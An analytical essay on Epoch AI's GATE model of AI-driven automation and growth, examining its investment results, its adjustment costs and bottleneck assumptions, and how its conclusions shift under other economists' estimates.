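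### Five uses for a dollar

The world economy starts with yearly output of about $110 trillion, and the planner can put each dollar to one of five uses. The table shows roughly how the world divided its spending at the start of 2025, based on GATE's figures. The first two rows assume the world saves 27% of its output.

| Use | What the dollar does | Yearly spending at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Benefits people now | $80 trillion |
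| Ordinary capital | Adds buildings, machines and other equipment | $30 trillion |
| Chips | Adds computing capacity | $200 billion |
| Hardware research | Makes future chips cheaper per FLOP | $100 billion |
| Software research | Gets more out of every chip, old or new | $5 billion |

The research figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated spending on hardware research from Intel's budget of $17.5 billion, assuming that about 100 firms do such research and that their budgets fall steadily from the largest to the smallest. For software, it assumed 50,000 researchers who each earn $100,000. The software estimate leaves out the compute these researchers use for experiments, on which OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion in 2024.

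The planner also divides the existing compute between training and inference, and divides inference between tasks.

### What the planner maximises

At GATE's default settings, a person who consumes c in a year gets a benefit of

u(c) = (1 − c^(−0.45))/0.45

The planner chooses the spending path that maximises the total benefit over all future years:

∫ e^(−0.0475t) · u(c) dt

The discount rate of 4.75% is a 5% preference for consuming sooner, less 0.25% for population growth, because more people will be alive to benefit in the future.

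Another dollar matters less to people who already consume a lot. The benefit of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−1.45), where c is consumption, so it falls to 37% of its original level when consumption doubles and to 3.5% when consumption rises tenfold. An investment that pays off only when everyone is ten times richer has to return about $28 for each dollar invested to break even, before any discounting.

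This makes the planner more reluctant to invest when the economy is growing fast. A dollar invested for a year has to return about $1.10 if consumption per person grows 3% a year, and about $1.37 if it grows 20%. The planner still invests enormous sums in AI, because the returns in GATE are far higher than that.

### How work becomes output

With the default settings, output is

Y = A · W^0.65 · K^0.35

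K is ordinary capital, initially $450 trillion. W is effective labour, which combines the work of people and digital workers. A is the productivity of everything else. GATE keeps A constant, so AI can add workers to the economy but can't invent a better battery or a cheaper way to make steel. Users can also add a fixed resource such as land, which has no effect by default.

Effective labour combines all the tasks in the economy:

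W = (∫ wᵢ^(−0.65) di)^(−1/0.65)

Here wᵢ is the number of people and digital workers on task i. The value 0.65 appears in both formulas by coincidence. The elasticity of substitution is about 0.61, so tasks with too few workers limit output. For example, a million extra digital accountants add little if the economy is short of nurses.

If AI can do a share f of tasks and the supply of digital workers for them is unlimited, output can rise to at most (1 − f)^(−1.65) times its level without AI. This limit assumes that ordinary capital is fixed and that people move freely to the remaining tasks, as they do by default in GATE.

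| Share of tasks automated | Most that effective labour can multiply | Most that output can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 21 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 345 | 45 |

When half of all tasks are automated, effective labour doubles because each remaining task has twice as many people, then rises by a further factor of 2.9 because the automated tasks are no longer scarce. These effects make later tasks worth more in GATE. Raising the automated share from 20% to 30% lifts the limit on output by 25%, while raising it from 80% to 90% more than triples the limit.

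Output is lower than these limits because inference uses compute, especially for the most recently automated tasks. Once AI can do every task, the limit disappears. The planner can then build labour the way it builds machines, and output depends on how fast it can add both.

### How compute and efficiency grow

Let Q be the stock of computing capacity in FLOP a year, H the hardware efficiency of new chips and I_q the value of the chips the planner adds, at prices without adjustment costs. Then

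yearly change in Q = I_q · H − 0.3 · Q

The first term is new capacity, and the second is the 30% of existing capacity that wears out each year. Effective compute is C = Q · S, where S is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1.

Hardware research improves only the chips that the planner buys afterwards, while software research improves the whole stock at once. Algorithmic progress in GATE starts at 70% a year, so effective compute would rise 19% in the first year even if the planner bought no chips. The existing chips would lose 30% of their capacity, but each remaining FLOP would do 1.7 times as much.

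The largest training run grows each year by the effective compute the planner allocates to training. Trained models don't wear out, so this total never shrinks, while the compute used for inference each year doesn't accumulate.

Efficiency grows according to the same kind of equation for hardware and software. For software it is

growth rate of S = k · I_S^0.14 · S^(−0.32) · Λ

I_S is research spending, and k is a constant that makes the starting growth rate 70%. The exponent 0.14 means that research spending within a single year has strongly diminishing returns. Spending ten times as much raises the growth rate by only 38%, from 70% to about 97% a year. Epoch AI derived this exponent mainly from data on Stockfish, a chess program, because those were the best data available.

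The factor S^(−0.32) represents ideas becoming harder to find. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lowers its growth rate by 20%. For hardware the exponent is −0.077, so a doubling lowers growth by 5%. The last factor, Λ, is the number of orders of magnitude left before a technical limit, divided by the number left in 2025.

GATE's default limit for algorithmic efficiency is 10,000 times the 2025 level. At 100 times the 2025 level, efficiency is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, and Λ is 0.5. If research spending stayed the same, efficiency would then grow by only 8% a year. But the exponents are uncertain. Epoch AI's documentation gives different returns to research, which imply an exponent of about −0.11 for software and growth of 21% a year at the same point.

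### When a dollar is worth the same in every use

If a dollar spent on chips did more good than a dollar spent on consumption, the planner could do better by moving some money to chips. In the best plan, therefore, the last dollar spent on each of the five uses does the same amount of good. This is the marginal rule, V′(C) = p, applied to several goods.

Let v be the value of one more unit of something, in dollars of today's consumption, and p the cost of the last unit the planner buys. The condition is

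1 = v_K/p_K = v_Q/p_Q = 0.14 · v_H · ΔH/I_H = 0.14 · v_S · ΔS/I_S

The first two terms after the 1 cover ordinary capital and computing capacity. The other two cover research, and ΔH and ΔS are the year's gains in efficiency. The planner should spend 14% of the value of a year's progress on the research that produces it. For example, if the year's algorithmic progress is worth $700 billion, the planner should spend $98 billion on software research.

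The same condition applies to the use of compute. The last FLOP should be worth as much in training as in inference, and as much on one automated task as on another. The only exception is a use where even the first dollar or FLOP would be worth more elsewhere, so the planner allocates nothing to it.

GATE has no simple formula for the solution, so a computer searches for it. The computer starts with a guess for five independent choices in each of 160 years, or 800 numbers, and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction raises total benefit. The reported results usually cover only the first 80 years. Without the later years, the planner would consume everything just before the end of the reported period, because nothing after it would count.

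### What makes compute expensive

In GATE, chips depreciate by 30% a year, compared with 6.5% for ordinary capital. At 30%, a third of a chip purchase remains after three years and a sixth after five. Epoch AI took the chip rate from a study of 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer, which failed after an average of about 2.8 years.

New chips also make old ones less valuable. In GATE, hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5% a year, so a dollar's worth of chips is worth about 55 cents after one year, because the chips wear out and replacements get cheaper. If the planner requires a 10% return, the chips have to produce 55 cents of benefit in that year to be worth buying, compared with only about 16 cents for ordinary capital.

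Technical limits matter later. GATE caps hardware efficiency at 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting level. Epoch AI based the cap on the energy efficiency of an ideal chip and electricity at a tenth of today's price. The cap assumes 4-bit arithmetic, but the starting level assumes the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. With 16 bits for both, the cap would be about ten times lower.

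The heat limit in GATE is even further off, at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which would use energy equal to about 1% of what the Earth radiates into space. Usable compute is Q/(1 + Q/C_L), where Q is the compute stock and C_L is the limit, so half of the stock would be unusable when Q reached C_L. At the starting stock of 10^28 FLOP a year, the loss is negligible. Heat should not be a major constraint before full automation, because full automation takes a training run of about 10^34 FLOP of effective compute with maximum inference.

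GATE omits a limit on the size of training runs that could matter sooner. Chips in a large run have to exchange data, and some steps must wait for others. *GATE* cites research that puts severe limits on training between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Even if algorithms reached GATE's 10,000-fold limit, a run of 10^34 FLOP in effective compute would take 10^30 actual FLOP, within that range. Beyond such a limit, more money would not buy a larger run with current methods.

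### Adjustment costs

The largest cost in GATE comes from growing quickly. To add chips worth I_q without adjustment costs, the planner has to spend

I_Q = Q/(χ·a·H) · [(1 + a·I_q·H/Q)^χ − 1]

The timescale a is two years by default. Epoch AI based it on 635 chip factory projects, in which construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years depending on the region. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI had no comparable data for the exponent and chose a default of 4 because chip supply chains seem harder to expand than ordinary industry, for which it uses 2.

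Let x be the new capacity as a share of the existing stock. The average price of a chip, relative to its price without adjustment costs, is then

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1]/(8x)

At x = 0.5, this is (2^4 − 1)/4, or 3.75. The last chip costs (1 + 2x)^3 times the price without adjustment costs, which is 8 times at x = 0.5. The planner's decision depends on this last-chip cost, because buying one more chip also raises the cost of the whole expansion.

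| New capacity in a year, as a share of the stock | Net growth after wear | Average price | Price of the last chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 30% | none | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.75 times | 8 times |
| 100% | 70% | 10 times | 27 times |
| 190% | 160% | 35 times | 111 times |

In the second row, the adjustment cost applies even though the stock doesn't grow. Replacing the 30% of chips that wear out costs more than twice their normal price, although a stable industry would already have the factories it needed. For ordinary capital, replacing worn-out equipment adds only about 3% to the cost.

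(Epoch AI's documentation describes the cost of fast growth in ordinary capital as much higher than it is in the model. It states that about 70% of an investment equal to the whole stock would be lost. The formula gives a loss of 27%.)

### What fast growth has really cost

The world's computing capacity has grown faster than in most of these examples. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that it grew 2.6-fold over a year, which corresponds to the last row of the table. At that rate, GATE's formula would raise the average cost of one H100's worth of capacity about 35-fold, from an H100 price of $30,000 to about $1 million. Treating growth as continuous, rather than in yearly steps, lowers the increase to about 15-fold, for a cost of about $450,000.

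Actual costs are far below what the formula gives. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or 1.7 times GATE's chip price. This is only one site, and newer chips provide the same computing power more cheaply, so the true cost of fast growth could be somewhat higher than this ratio suggests, but it would have to be many times higher to match the formula.

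Part of the difference arises because GATE's formula raises costs whenever computing capacity, measured in FLOP, grows quickly, even if the growth comes from better chips that need no more factories. If chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, as Epoch AI has found since 2023, increasing capacity 2.6-fold in a year requires only about 1.7 times as many dollars' worth of chips.

Scarcity can also cause delays without raising the price. In May 2026, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Customers may therefore be waiting for capacity they would buy at current prices. If chip makers can charge more when supply is short, the $30,000 price of an H100 already includes some of the cost of scarcity.

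Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant. In GATE, steady growth keeps x constant, so adjustment costs would not rise over time. But actual costs might rise as AI chips take up more of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity.

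The milder settings in Epoch AI's ranges come closer to actual prices. With an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, 2.6-fold growth raises the price to about four times what it would be without adjustment costs, or $123,000 per H100. GATE's default settings therefore probably overstate the cost of growing at recent rates. If so, they are not the reason the planner buys so much compute.

### The results

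Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE's default run puts optimal AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24% of gross world product. The announced spending plan for Stargate, an AI infrastructure project led by OpenAI, totaled $500 billion. An earlier post introducing *GATE* gave the optimum as 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion, and called that figure unrealistic.

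An investment of $25 trillion is nearly as large as the world's total saving. GATE's planner gets much of the money by investing less in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If all of the money came from this source, the world's stock of ordinary capital would shrink by about 5.5% in the first year, reducing output by about 2%. If it all came from consumption, consumption would fall by about 30%.

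In GATE, output growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, compared with about 3% in recent decades. Growth above 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth, requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected GATE to produce explosive growth eventually but were surprised by how early growth accelerated. They consider GATE's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to come true.

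At GATE's starting values, the whole stock of chips would cost only $10 billion without adjustment costs. Under the model's adjustment-cost formula, spending $200 billion on chips in a year adds 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year of capacity, which would cost $13 billion without adjustment costs. Most of the starting budget therefore goes to the added cost of expanding the stock quickly. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the same $200 billion would buy about ten times as much capacity.

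If the planner spent all $25 trillion on chips, it would add about 5.4 × 10^28 FLOP a year. That is 125 times the spending for only about 4.3 times the new capacity. At the margin, the planner would pay about $1,700 for chips that would cost $1 without adjustment costs. Some of the $25 trillion goes to research, but even if only half went to chips, the planner would still pay about $1,000 for those chips.

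The size of the investment therefore depends mostly on how much earlier automation is worth in GATE. The model's planner is certain that AI will eventually do all human work and that each extra FLOP makes this happen sooner. An investor who doubted either assumption would not pay a thousand times the normal price for chips.

### How GATE reaches a third of tasks by 2027

A rough calculation from GATE's defaults shows where the fast growth comes from. Suppose the planner spends $25 trillion a year on chips and uses half of all effective compute for training. Hardware efficiency grows 27.5% a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 70%. The share of tasks includes the effect of maximum inference.

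| End of year | Computing capacity, FLOP a year | Largest training run, effective compute | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 | 10% |
| 2026 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^28 | 21% |
| 2027 | 8 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^29 | 34% |

In GATE, the largest training run grows a hundredfold in the first year, almost entirely by using chips that already existed. In one year, the model's starting stock of chips can do 200 times the compute of the initial largest run, and the planner can immediately put half of that stock into a single run.

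No real developer can do this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and each divides its share between many uses. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By this calculation, GATE's planner could reach ten times that in its first year.

The later growth would also be hard to achieve physically. By the end of 2027, the planner's training run would have used about 1.7 × 10^29 actual FLOP, not counting gains from better algorithms. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an Epoch AI study of power, chips, data and communication delays, concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity likely to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. GATE includes such constraints only as a higher price, so a planner with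 $25 trillion a year can reach nearly the same scale two or three years earlier.

### A simpler calculation from wages

Potlogea and Ho also argue for huge investments without relying on GATE's equations, citing a 2024 calculation by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, much of that money would go to the owners of AI instead. Bringing full automation forward by a year would therefore be worth up to $50 trillion when that year came.

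The value today depends on how far away that year is. If full automation is 20 years off and the interest rate is 5%, bringing it forward by one year is worth about $19 trillion now. At 10% interest, it is worth $7 trillion. At the 5% rate, even investors who expected to capture only a tenth of wages could justify spending $1.9 trillion to bring automation forward by one year.

Spending $25 trillion every year is harder to justify this way. Ten years of it would cost almost $200 trillion in present value at 5% interest. If investors captured all wages, this would pay only if it brought full automation forward from 20 years away to about 11. The argument supports investments in the trillions much more easily than it supports GATE's result.

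It also leaves out the cost of running the AI. At 2025 prices and with 2025 algorithms, enough chips to match every human worker in GATE would cost $170 trillion, and replacing the 30% that wore out each year would cost $51 trillion, as much as the entire wage bill. Profits appear only once effective compute gets much cheaper. If it became a hundred times cheaper, replacement would cost about $500 billion a year, leaving almost all of the wages as profit.

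A planner and an investor would value the $50 trillion differently. If AI did exactly the work people do now, output would stay the same, and the owners of AI would gain what workers lost. The planner gains when digital workers produce more than people could, or when people move to other work that adds to output. Both happen in GATE. The wage calculation therefore better explains why investors might want to spend trillions than why the world should.

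### Why training falls to zero

GATE's planner stops training when a larger run would neither make new tasks possible nor make digital workers cheaper. Epoch AI says this happens at full automation, but GATE's equations imply that some training would continue after that. With maximum inference, a run of 10^34 in effective compute makes every task possible, but larger runs, up to 10^36.5, still reduce the inference needed for the hardest tasks.

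In GATE, scaling training past 10^36.5 is no longer worthwhile, but the planner can still benefit from more chips, which provide more digital workers. Better algorithms also help because they let each chip run more of these workers.

This result follows from the fixed list of tasks. People can already do everything on the list, and AI can only do more of it. In GATE, a better model cannot design a drug that no human team could have found, and the economy cannot create new kinds of work. If the list grew as AI improved, the planner would keep training as long as the new tasks were valuable enough to cover the cost. The same would be true if a better model could do a task to a higher standard that customers would pay for.

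In GATE, the planner stops training once it has trained a model with the compute needed for the hardest task. Epoch AI chose that amount of compute, so the stopping point is an assumption. Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

GATE's results depend on its equations and settings, and Epoch AI does not present them as its own forecasts. It considers GATE most useful for showing the general pattern of automation and describes the specific numbers as much less reliable. The search for the best plan can also fail with extreme settings, so the software compares each solution with simpler plans and warns users if a simpler one does better.

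GATE omits robots, shortages of training data and the delay while businesses learn to use AI, and including these would slow the growth it predicts. It also omits AI's effect on science and technology outside computing, which would speed growth up. Adding just one of the factors that slow growth would not necessarily make the model more accurate overall, since some of the missing benefits may be just as large.

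GATE's planner invests most heavily before AI produces much, because chips and training have to come before the work they make possible. A good investment can therefore bring in as little early revenue as a bad one. If nearly all of the expected return comes from tasks that AI can't yet do, investors can't use early revenue to tell the two apart.

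## How the answer moves when the assumptions change

Under GATE's default assumptions, its planner starts by investing about 24% of world output in AI. Epoch AI has published simulations that change a few of these assumptions, and two economists have tried other changes in GATE's online sandbox. The remaining effects below are calculated from GATE's equations without a simulation, so they show how the return on compute changes but not how the planner would rearrange its spending in response.

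### The compute that automation takes

GATE's users can set the effective compute needed for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. The table is calculated from the automation function and keeps the FLOP gap at 55% of the distance between the largest run of early 2025 and the full-automation requirement. The last column uses the previous section's limit on output, which assumes unlimited digital workers.

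| Compute for full automation | Training run at which broad automation begins | Tasks automated per tenfold increase | Rise in the limit on output from the first tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^26.5 | 22% | 60% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^28.1 | 15% | 36% |
| 10^41 | 10^30.1 | 11% | 23% |

A lower requirement makes the next tenfold increase in compute more valuable, but it also makes scaling stop paying sooner. The stopping point for training moves by the same eight orders of magnitude as the requirement.

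If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year from the start of 2025, full automation would take about 4 years at the low end and 11 years at the high end. The 11-year figure is unrealistic, because the actual FLOP in a training run would have to grow about 40 million-fold.

At the low end, broad automation would begin with a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which xAI's Grok 4 exceeded in 2025. Grok 4 doesn't refute the low end, because under that assumption a model of its size would be able to do only about 15% of tasks, even with maximum inference.

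With a smaller FLOP gap, investors have to spend for longer before they see any new automation, but the returns come faster once it begins. If the gap is 40% of the distance, with the default requirement, broad automation needs a training run of 10^29.7 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase in compute automates 21% of tasks. At 80%, broad automation would already have begun by 2025, and each tenfold increase would automate only 10%.

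The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin varied the FLOP gap and the compute requirement in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. Setting the FLOP gap to 40% delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. With the highest compute requirement, the simulated world economy was still growing about 10% a year in 2030. Fradkin found it suspicious that the results depended so much on the FLOP gap, which nobody knows how to estimate. Benzell objected that even the most pessimistic settings he could choose led to a takeoff.

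### Patience and risk aversion

Users can set the discount rate between 3% and 7%. Raising it from 3% to 7% reduces the present value of a benefit by 15% if the benefit is 4 years away and by 35% if it is 11 years away. The discount rate therefore matters more if full automation takes more compute and so arrives later.

Risk aversion, η, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, has a much larger effect when the economy is growing fast. The default is 1.45 and the range runs from 1 to 6. If consumption per person grows 20% in a year, a dollar invested for that year has to return $1.26 at η = 1, $1.37 at the default and $3.14 at η = 6. At the default η, changing the discount rate from 3% to 7% raises the required return only from $1.34 to $1.40.

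The effect is even larger for investments that pay off after a long boom. If people are ten times richer by then, a dollar invested today has to return $10 at η = 1, about $28 at the default η and $1 million at η = 6, before any discounting. A very risk-averse planner would therefore leave most of the investment to its richer successors.

The same parameter sets how averse people are to risk. At η = 2, a person is indifferent between keeping their present consumption and a bet with equal chances of doubling it or losing a third. At GATE's default value, they would accept the same bet with a possible loss of up to 41%. GATE therefore can't represent someone who dislikes such gambles but is still willing to save for a rich future.

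Benzell thinks the parameter is mostly a confusing way to set the saving rate, and he would let users choose that rate directly. Governments can change it by running deficits, and automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. A model with a single planner and one set of preferences leaves out both effects.

### Conflicting defaults

The tables in *GATE* disagree with the explanatory notes on several default values.

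| Parameter | In the table | In the notes |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Risk aversion | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Exponent on software research | 0.0625 | 0.14 |
| Limit on algorithmic efficiency | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Starting software research, per year | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Starting world output | $110 trillion | $105 trillion |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the parameters. The research exponent matters more, because a tenfold increase in research spending would raise algorithmic growth by 38% with an exponent of 0.14 but only 15% with an exponent of 0.0625. The 0.0625 value is almost certainly a mistake, because it falls outside the range given in the same table, and Epoch AI's constant for software research matches an exponent of 0.14 and spending of $5 billion.

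### How bottlenecks limit output

GATE represents the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter ρ, which sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The default ρ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of 0.61. The strictest setting, −5, gives 0.17, which means tasks can hardly replace each other. A ρ of −0.2 gives 0.83.

The limit on output in the previous section, (1 − f)^(−1.65), where f is the share of tasks AI can do, applies only at the default ρ. To find the limit for any ρ, let each task start with one unit of labour, so that effective labour is

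W = (∫ wᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Because ρ is negative, wᵢ^ρ falls to zero when the number of workers on a task becomes infinite, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of those has 1/(1 − f) units of labour. Then

W = [(1 − f) · (1 − f)^(−ρ)]^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

Output is proportional to W^0.65 if ordinary capital is fixed, so it multiplies by

(1 − f)^(−0.65·(1 − 1/ρ))

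When AI can do half of all tasks, the limit on output is 3.1 at the default, 1.7 at ρ = −5 and 15 at ρ = −0.2. The table shows how output approaches these limits as the planner adds digital workers. Its columns give the number of digital workers on each automated task per person who originally did it.

| ρ | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
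| −0.65 | 1.77 | 2.32 | 2.91 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| −0.2 | 1.79 | 2.54 | 4.39 | 6.55 | 14.9 |

With three digital workers per person, output is nearly the same in every row. The strength of bottlenecks therefore matters little for the first investments in running AI but a great deal for later ones. An investor could infer little about ρ from early productivity gains.

A lower limit also means the planner should stop adding chips sooner. Suppose AI can already do the easiest half of tasks at GATE's minimum inference cost. Chips for one digital worker per person on all those tasks would cost about $5.5 billion with 2025 prices and algorithms. If each dollar of chips has to produce 55 cents of benefit a year, as in the previous section, the planner should stop at about 10 digital workers per person at ρ = −5 (about $57 billion of chips), 1,150 at the default (about $6 trillion) and 29,000 at ρ =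 −0.2 (about $160 trillion).

(This calculation puts the same number of digital workers on every automated task for each person who did it, and leaves out adjustment costs. A real planner would put more workers on the tasks that take the least compute.)

A limit on what AI can do has a similar effect on training. If no model could ever do more than 30% of tasks, larger training runs would stop being useful at about 10^31.9 FLOP of effective compute, about 40,000 times less than the 10^36.5 FLOP without that limit.

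### Weak links

Growth economists often call such bottlenecks weak links, because output depends most on the tasks that improve least. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3, equivalent to ρ = −2.3. They ask what would happen if AI did all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of output, with infinite productivity. The gain is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

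where s is the share of output paid for that work. With s at one third, output rises by only about 18%.

The elasticity accounts for much of the difference from GATE. With GATE's default elasticity, the same formula gives a gain of 87%. The formula also assumes that nobody moves into the remaining jobs. If the cognitive workers moved into those jobs and doubled the labour there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 18%.

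GATE's default comes from economy-wide estimates of the elasticity, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. When labour gets expensive, firms can automate more tasks, which makes capital seem a better substitute for labour than it is within a fixed set of tasks. If they are right, GATE's default is probably too high.

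The share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power soared. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. The decline is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs is below 1, but it doesn't show whether the elasticity is closer to 0.3 or 0.6.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth in an economy where automation also helps produce new ideas. If machines keep improving at their historical rate relative to people, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. In a second simulation, where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor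 puts growth in this scenario at 13% by 2040, but expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30% by then.

The speed of automation is the other main difference between the two models. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 72% of tasks in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. They count all machines, whereas GATE counts only AI. With GATE's defaults, AI takes over about 10% of the remaining tasks each year from 2025 to 2027, according to the rough calculation in the previous section.

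Their simulations fix the shares of output spent on research and new capital, with capital investment at 20%, instead of calculating the best level of investment. The economy therefore can't respond to better AI by saving a larger share of output. GATE's planner can move a quarter of world output into AI at once, so some of GATE's faster growth comes from a choice the other model rules out.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was that year. Improving the machines for tasks already automated soon brings little gain, because other tasks (the "weak links") limit output. Most of the benefit therefore comes from extending machines to new tasks. For AI, this suggests that training more capable models is worth more in the long run than running existing models on a larger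 scale.

But that result depends on an unusual estimate of how many tasks businesses had automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti made using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. With that estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum difference falls to 0.1 points.

### Low estimates and the case against bottlenecks

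Daron Acemoglu's estimates are lower still. Potlogea and Ho cite his prediction that AI will raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. Jones and Tonetti express his estimate as less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year. They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of Acemoglu's empirical assumptions and got 0.7 points.

Acemoglu's figure would still justify substantial investment. Suppose world output, otherwise constant at $110 trillion, rose by 2% over ten years and stayed that much higher. At an interest rate of 10%, the total gains would be worth about $14 trillion today. The world's total spending on AI over all time, including the cost of running it, should not exceed that amount in present value. GATE's planner spends $25 trillion in the first year alone.

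His estimate covers a limited set of tasks over one decade, so it is weak evidence about the value of automating most work later. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains to come late, because growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. An investor who agreed with both economists might expect low returns for years and still see a reason to fund research into more capable models.

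Potlogea and Ho conclude from GATE that people overrate such bottlenecks. They found that growth usually surged within a few years even with ρ well below the default. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies weak links as the main reason economists expect less growth than AI researchers do.

The simulations support a narrower conclusion than Potlogea and Ho's. Bottlenecks don't prevent fast growth if AI soon becomes able to do every task and the world is willing to pay for it. GATE assumes that AI will gain this ability, and its planner can commit the money without persuading lenders or voters. The results hold across many settings, but all of them keep these two features.

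### The three add-ons

Epoch AI built three optional changes into GATE to make its results less extreme.

The *research wedge* makes the planner undervalue research, as private investors do. With a wedge of 10, the planner believes that $10 billion of research spending will achieve only what $1 billion actually would. It plans every future year on that belief and sticks to the plan, even though research keeps doing better than expected. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, a wedge of 10 barely changed initial AI investment.

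The wedge is a weak test of what happens when investors capture only part of the benefits. With GATE's exponent of 0.14 on research spending, a wedge of 10 lowers the expected return on the next research dollar by only 28%. If the value of progress stayed the same, the planner would cut research by about 31%, while an investor who kept a tenth of the return would cut it by 93%. The wedge also doesn't affect the expected return on chips.

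(The formula for the wedge printed in *GATE* seems to be missing a factor. As written, a wedge of 10 would make research look about seven times more valuable at the margin, not less.)

*Investor uncertainty* makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The planner considers several automation functions that are identical up to some point, after which all but one level off. When the training run passes the point where a function would level off, the planner learns whether automation has continued and changes its plans. In GATE, the true function always leads to full automation.

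Potlogea and Ho combined the wedge with a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. This reduced initial AI investment from 24% of gross world product to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. The reduction is modest because the first stage of automation is valuable even if automation goes no further. Going from 10% to 30% of tasks raises the limit on output by about 51% at the default settings, which would eventually be worth up to $56 trillion a year.

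The third add-on assumes that *workers can't change tasks*, so people whose task AI takes over add nothing to the remaining tasks. The limit on output then becomes (1 − f)^(0.65/ρ). When AI can do half of all tasks, output can at most double at the default ρ, instead of rising 3.1-fold. At ρ = −5, it can rise by at most 9%.

With all three add-ons, GATE's economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. But this simulation keeps the substitution parameter ρ at −0.65. Judging by the 9% figure, immobile workers and a low elasticity would together delay most of the gains until AI could do nearly all tasks. In that case, output could rise by at most 35% even at 90% automation.

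Assuming that workers can never change tasks is extreme, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because many would retrain or move. GATE has no intermediate setting in which workers take several years to change tasks.

### Spending to learn

Uncertainty lowers the expected return on a large investment, but it can also justify a smaller one made mainly to gain information. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to find out whether automation will stop at 30%. Spending a further $10 trillion brings benefits worth $15 trillion if automation will continue past that point, and nothing if it won't. For simplicity, the first trillion has no other benefit and all amounts are in present value.

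With even odds, committing the whole $11 trillion now loses $3.5 trillion on average:

0.5 × 15 − 11 = −3.5

If the developer can wait for the result before spending the $10 trillion, the expected gain is $1.5 trillion:

0.5 × (15 − 10) − 1 = 1.5

The first trillion is therefore worth spending for the information, even though it earns nothing directly. This holds as long as the chance that automation will continue is above 20%, whereas committing everything at once is worthwhile only if that chance is above 73%.

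The benefit depends on how reliable the test is. Suppose the test has a 40% chance of wrongly suggesting that automation will continue when it is going to stop. The developer then sometimes spends $10 trillion for nothing, and the expected gain of $1.5 trillion becomes an expected loss of $0.5 trillion. In this example, the test is worth its cost only if that error rate is below 30%.

A small training run may not show whether automation will level off. In GATE's uncertainty add-on, the possible automation functions give identical results until one of them levels off, so the planner has to train a model large enough to reach that point. If the possible limit is 30% of tasks, reaching it takes about 10^31.9 FLOP of effective compute, which requires a training run of at least 10^29.4 FLOP with maximum inference.

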